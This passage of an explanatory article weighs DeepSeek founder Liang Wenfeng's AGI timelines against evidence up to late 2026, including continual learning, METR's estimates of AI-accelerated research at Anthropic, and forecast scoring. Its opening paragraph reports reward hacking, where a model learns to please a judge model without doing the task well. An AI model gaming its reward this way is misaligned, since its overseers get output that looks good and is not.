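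One reason for the gap is that no simple program can tell whether a business plan is sound or an essay is good. Developers can train another model to judge, but the model in training may learn to get high scores from the judge without doing the task well, a problem called reward hacking. Guo and colleagues used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer use led to reward hacking. They also found that R1's biggest gains in following general instructions came when they added general training data, so its skill at mathematics hadn't been enough for that.

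Contest problems also come with all the information a contestant needs and have to be solved within hours. But most jobs depend on things nobody has written down, which is why Liang thinks models also need continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training.

DeepSeek's V3.2 report contains a more direct test. The company built more than 1,800 artificial environments in which an agent had to carry out tasks with tools, and trained a version of the model on them. That version improved on outside tests of tool use that it hadn't trained on, so skills did carry over from one set of tool-using tasks to another. Training only on coding and search didn't improve those scores.

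The independent scores are uneven in a similar way. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, DeepSeek's newest model got 28%, against 46% for Claude Opus 5.5. That was the best score of any model with open weights (weights anyone can download). On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, it got 13%, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. But the science tasks are checkable too, since a model passes only if its work passes every test, and GPT-6 Astra's score shows that models can do them. DeepSeek's weakness there may come from its model's size or training data, so it isn't evidence of a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach.

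There is a good case that the method will spread further. No simple rule can score a proof, but DeepSeekMath-V2 made proofs something a model could learn from, because finding a fault in a proof is often easier than writing the proof. The same may be true of legal arguments or experimental designs. The artificial environments in V3.2 are another way to make ordinary work checkable.

Checkable skills could also help indirectly. Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments, so a model good at both can speed up work on whatever is still missing. Liang makes this argument in the transcript, saying the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model is to help the company build the one after it.

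All of this, however, requires people to supply the problems, build the environments or grade the first examples. Liang told investors that about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and that progress in AI depended on this work at this stage. DeepSeek's models came close to the self-learning he had hoped for in 2024 in contest mathematics, but elsewhere the company still relies heavily on people to show its models what a good answer looks like.

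## How the forecast stands in December 2026

Liang's two-year period ended on 17 July 2026, and his five- and ten-year periods run to July 2029 and July 2034. 香港中通社's *DeepSeek梁文鋒首度躋身全球最富50人* (2026) gives his birth year as 1985, so the lifetime limit would fall around 2065 if he lives to 80. Because AGI from any company counts, most of the evidence on the two-year date comes from American companies.

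### What Liang said about timing in 2026

Two months before the two-year date, someone at DeepSeek's investor meeting asked in the chat how much longer AGI would take and whether Chinese hardware could catch up in that time. The only record of the answer is the unconfirmed transcript, although *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript's contents.

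Liang gave no year for AGI. He said Chinese models should be roughly level with foreign ones within one or two years, and might be able to replace them before the end of 2026. But he said that would not be AGI, which would at least have to be capable of continual learning. His "one or two years" is easy to mistake for a new AGI forecast. He also doubted that chip production would still be holding China back in five years.

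Investors also asked him twice when continual learning would arrive. He gave no date either time, and said nobody had yet found a method that really worked. He compared the search to a lucky dip, which anyone can enter at little cost without knowing who will win. Momentum Works, the firm behind The Low Down, translated both answers but left out the question about AGI, so its readers could think nobody had asked it.

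Liang was much more certain that AGI would come than he was about the date. He told investors that DeepSeek would definitely achieve it if the team stayed together, and that other problems might delay it by a year or so. This claim goes further than his 2024 forecast, which did not depend on DeepSeek succeeding. But he was raising money at the time, partly to keep that team together, so he had a reason to sound confident.

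He neither repeated nor withdrew his 2024 numbers. But if he thought in May that AGI needed a method nobody had found, he can hardly have expected AGI by July. In late October, English-language coverage still took his views from the May meeting, as in EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

### Liang's roadmap

In 2024 Liang had said that people inside DeepSeek disagreed about the route to AGI. By 2026 he called the route fairly clear, while allowing that other companies might see it differently. He described it as a staircase:

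1. **Language models** learn from large amounts of text.
2. **Chain of thought** lets a model reason before it answers. Liang called this the step for 2025.
3. **Agents** carry out longer tasks with tools. This was the step for 2026.
4. **Continual learning** lets a model go on learning after its training.
5. **Self-improvement** begins when a model can research and develop its own next version.
6. **Robots** bring that intelligence into the physical world, where they can do housework or look after old people.

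Each step uses the ones before it. For example, an agent relies on chain of thought, which relies on a language model. Liang also thinks each step has a limit. He said agents will eventually solve every problem they are capable of solving but still be unable to replace an employee.

His example was a new employee who spends two months getting to know a company. After that, the boss can say "call Xiao Wang over" and the employee knows who Xiao Wang is. With a model, someone has to explain who he is, what his job is, where he sits and how to approach him. Liang believes current models already outperform people when they have full context and clear instructions. But nobody can write down everything an employee has picked up.

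The difficulty is that a model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, stay fixed after training. The model can use text it is given, including notes from earlier work, but reading them doesn't change the parameters. Developers can train it again on new material, but this often damages skills it already had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A continual learner would have to learn from new experience without losing what it already knew, using little enough computing power to keep going for months.

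Liang puts continual learning before self-improvement because he thinks the lack of it is the main thing holding agents back. Researchers learn from failed experiments over long projects, and an agent that forgets its failures will repeat them. Once a model can learn as it works, he expects it to be able to do everything people can, including AI research. It could then help build the next model and, later, robots. He would rather leave robots until that help is available, because developing them by hand takes a great deal of data and labour.

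That reasoning helps identify a probable error in the transcript. In Momentum Works' translation, Liang says that once continual learning is solved, "general intelligence becomes easy". The Chinese text has the same wording, but he probably said "embodied intelligence", meaning robots. He then describes the alternative as tiring work that needs a lot of data and labour, much as he had described robotics earlier in the meeting. So the line shouldn't be quoted as a promise that AGI will quickly follow continual learning.

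Liang also came closer to defining AGI than he had in 2024. Leaving robots aside, he said, he wants AGI to develop the next version of the model. He sees no critical threshold at which it would suddenly become able to do this, but he thinks progress is non-linear because AI speeds up AI research. If he is right, people watching the same progress could reasonably disagree by years about when AGI arrived.

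The pace of the earlier steps in the staircase is a poor guide to how long continual learning will take. Before 2025 began, OpenAI had already shown that chain-of-thought training worked, but nobody has done the same for continual learning. The staircase is therefore not a good basis for expecting continual learning in 2027 and self-improvement in 2028.

### Chen Deli's longer horizon

DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli used a longer timescale at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. In Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*, which calls him Victor Chen, he says that today's problems can be solved if we look at a "10 to 20 year horizon for AGI". That would mean roughly 2035 to 2045, all of it after Liang's ten-year date.

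Chen used the same time spans to talk about jobs, though, not to answer a question about when AGI would arrive. He expected AI to start replacing some jobs in five to ten years and thought it might replace most of them in ten to twenty. He didn't say AGI was impossible before 2035.

Like Liang, Chen attributed much of current models' unevenness to their inability to learn after training. But he thought fixing this would take more multimodality and embodied intelligence, so that models could learn in realistic environments. Liang puts robots last on the route to AGI and would add multimodality when needed. If Chen is right, DeepSeek may have to do some of that work earlier to get past the step it is stuck on.

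Chen and Liang also disagree about the pace of progress. Chen said progress becomes discontinuous once AI crosses certain thresholds, whereas Liang expects it to speed up without a jump. So DeepSeek may still have no agreed roadmap, even though Liang now thinks the route is clear.

### Did AGI arrive by July 2026?

Liang didn't specify a test for AGI in 2024, so how his forecast stands depends on which test we choose. The broadest test is whether AI can do human-level work in general.

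The case for saying yes rests on how much one general-purpose model can do. A year before the date, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Three years earlier, as Chen pointed out in Geopolitechs' transcript, ChatGPT often got grade-school mathematics wrong. General-purpose models also write software, draft documents and answer questions in almost every academic field. No single person has that range, and it seems odd to require AGI to do more than any human can.

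The case against is that, unlike olympiad questions, most work doesn't come as a clearly stated problem. People in ordinary jobs have to find out what needs doing, notice when instructions are wrong, and remember what happened last month.

The disagreement is about whether a model should get credit for work it could do if somebody else supplied all the context. If it should, AGI has arguably arrived. But employers pay people partly to work out the context for themselves, so a model that can't do this doesn't yet cover the range of intellectual work that people do. On that stricter reading, AGI didn't arrive by the two-year date.

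Some of the most detailed evidence, from OpenAI and the independent evaluation group METR, came out in November 2026, four months after the July date. A limitation that remained in November was presumably there in July too, so this evidence can show that AGI hadn't arrived by July, though an achievement in November wouldn't show that it had.

If AGI requires continual learning, there is little reason to call the forecast a success. Liang said in May that no method for it worked, so a laboratory would have had to find one in the next two months and keep it secret.

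However, continual learning may turn out to be unnecessary. A model with a long enough context window could read a company's files and its own notes before every task, and so do much of what an experienced employee does. Its developers could also train a new version every few months on what the last one got wrong. But notes only preserve what someone thought to write down, and people learn many skills by practice without being able to describe them. Models might also automate AI research first and then discover how to achieve continual learning, which would reverse the order Liang gave.

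### Can AI develop its own successor?

This test is the closest to what Liang told investors he wanted from AGI, and it has the best measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agent computing in a day, and quoted OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

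A 46% success rate is useful to a researcher who can check the results, but far too low for an agent working alone. If a project needed five such tasks to succeed in a row, the agent would finish it about 2% of the time (0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02). At 90% per task, it would finish 59% of the time. Real agents can retry and correct mistakes, so the true figure may be higher. But researchers probably hand over the tasks they expect agents to do well, and developing a new model takes far more than five tasks.

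According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

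METR relied partly on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. The difference may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI added about 0.8 and other causes about 0.2. Without AI the rate would be about 1.2, so progress is about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. That is a large effect, but it measures people and AI working together, so it doesn't show that a model can develop its successor alone.

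Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters because the remaining doubts about AGI mostly concern other kinds of work.

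METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also examined the models Anthropic had on 15 July, two days before Liang's two-year date, and found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. That threshold is meant to be crossed before full automation, so this is better evidence that AI was speeding up research in July than that it could do the research by itself.

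Models available to the public show the same trend. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported fast gains in the skills that matter for AI research, and growing difficulty in measuring them. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, one could reasonably say that AGI arrived before Liang's five-year date. But by this test, too, AGI hadn't arrived by July 2026.

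### How to score the dates

Liang attached no probabilities to his numbers, so scoring them means supplying some. Assume, purely for illustration, that there was a one-third chance of AGI arriving in each of the three periods:

| When AGI arrives | Chance as of July 2024 | Chance once the two-year date has failed |
|---|---|---|
| By July 2026 | 1/3 | 0 |
| July 2026 to July 2029 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| July 2029 to July 2034 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

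The last column divides each remaining chance by the total that remains (1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2). The chance of AGI by July 2029 has fallen from two-thirds to one-half, even though the chance for the second period has risen. This calculation uses only the fact that AGI didn't arrive. Someone impressed by the evidence from OpenAI and METR could reasonably move more of the remaining chance into the second period.

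A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving by July 2026 scores 0.0025, one who gave it a one-third chance scores 0.11, and one who gave it 90% scores 0.81. Missing the two-year date is therefore a small error if Liang meant it as one of several possibilities, and a large one only if he thought it very likely.

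The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal thirds, which leaves no chance of AGI arriving after 2034, although Liang's lifetime clause clearly allows for it. If we add a fourth period for any time after 2034 and give each period a one-quarter chance, the chance of AGI by July 2029 starts at one-half and falls to one-third once the first period passes without AGI.

The lifetime clause can't be scored in the same way. Liang said AGI "will" arrive but didn't say how sure he was. The clause could come true at any time but can't be proved wrong until about 2065, or later if "our lifetimes" includes people younger than he is. Two years without AGI are only about 5% of the 41 years between the interview and 2065, so they are very weak evidence against it.

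The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a more specific forecast in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), giving roughly even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. Liang thinks this is the ability AI lacks, and 2032 falls within his ten-year period.

Researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait, arguing in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that AI was probably decades away from automating all remote work. That would be later than all three of Liang's dates but could still fall within his lifetime. Forecasters often revise such dates, so either estimate may no longer be its author's view.

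A forecast is easiest to score when it has an event, a date and a probability. For example, if someone gives a 20% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029, anyone could score that forecast in January 2029. Its Brier score would be 0.04 if the event hadn't happened and 0.64 if it had.
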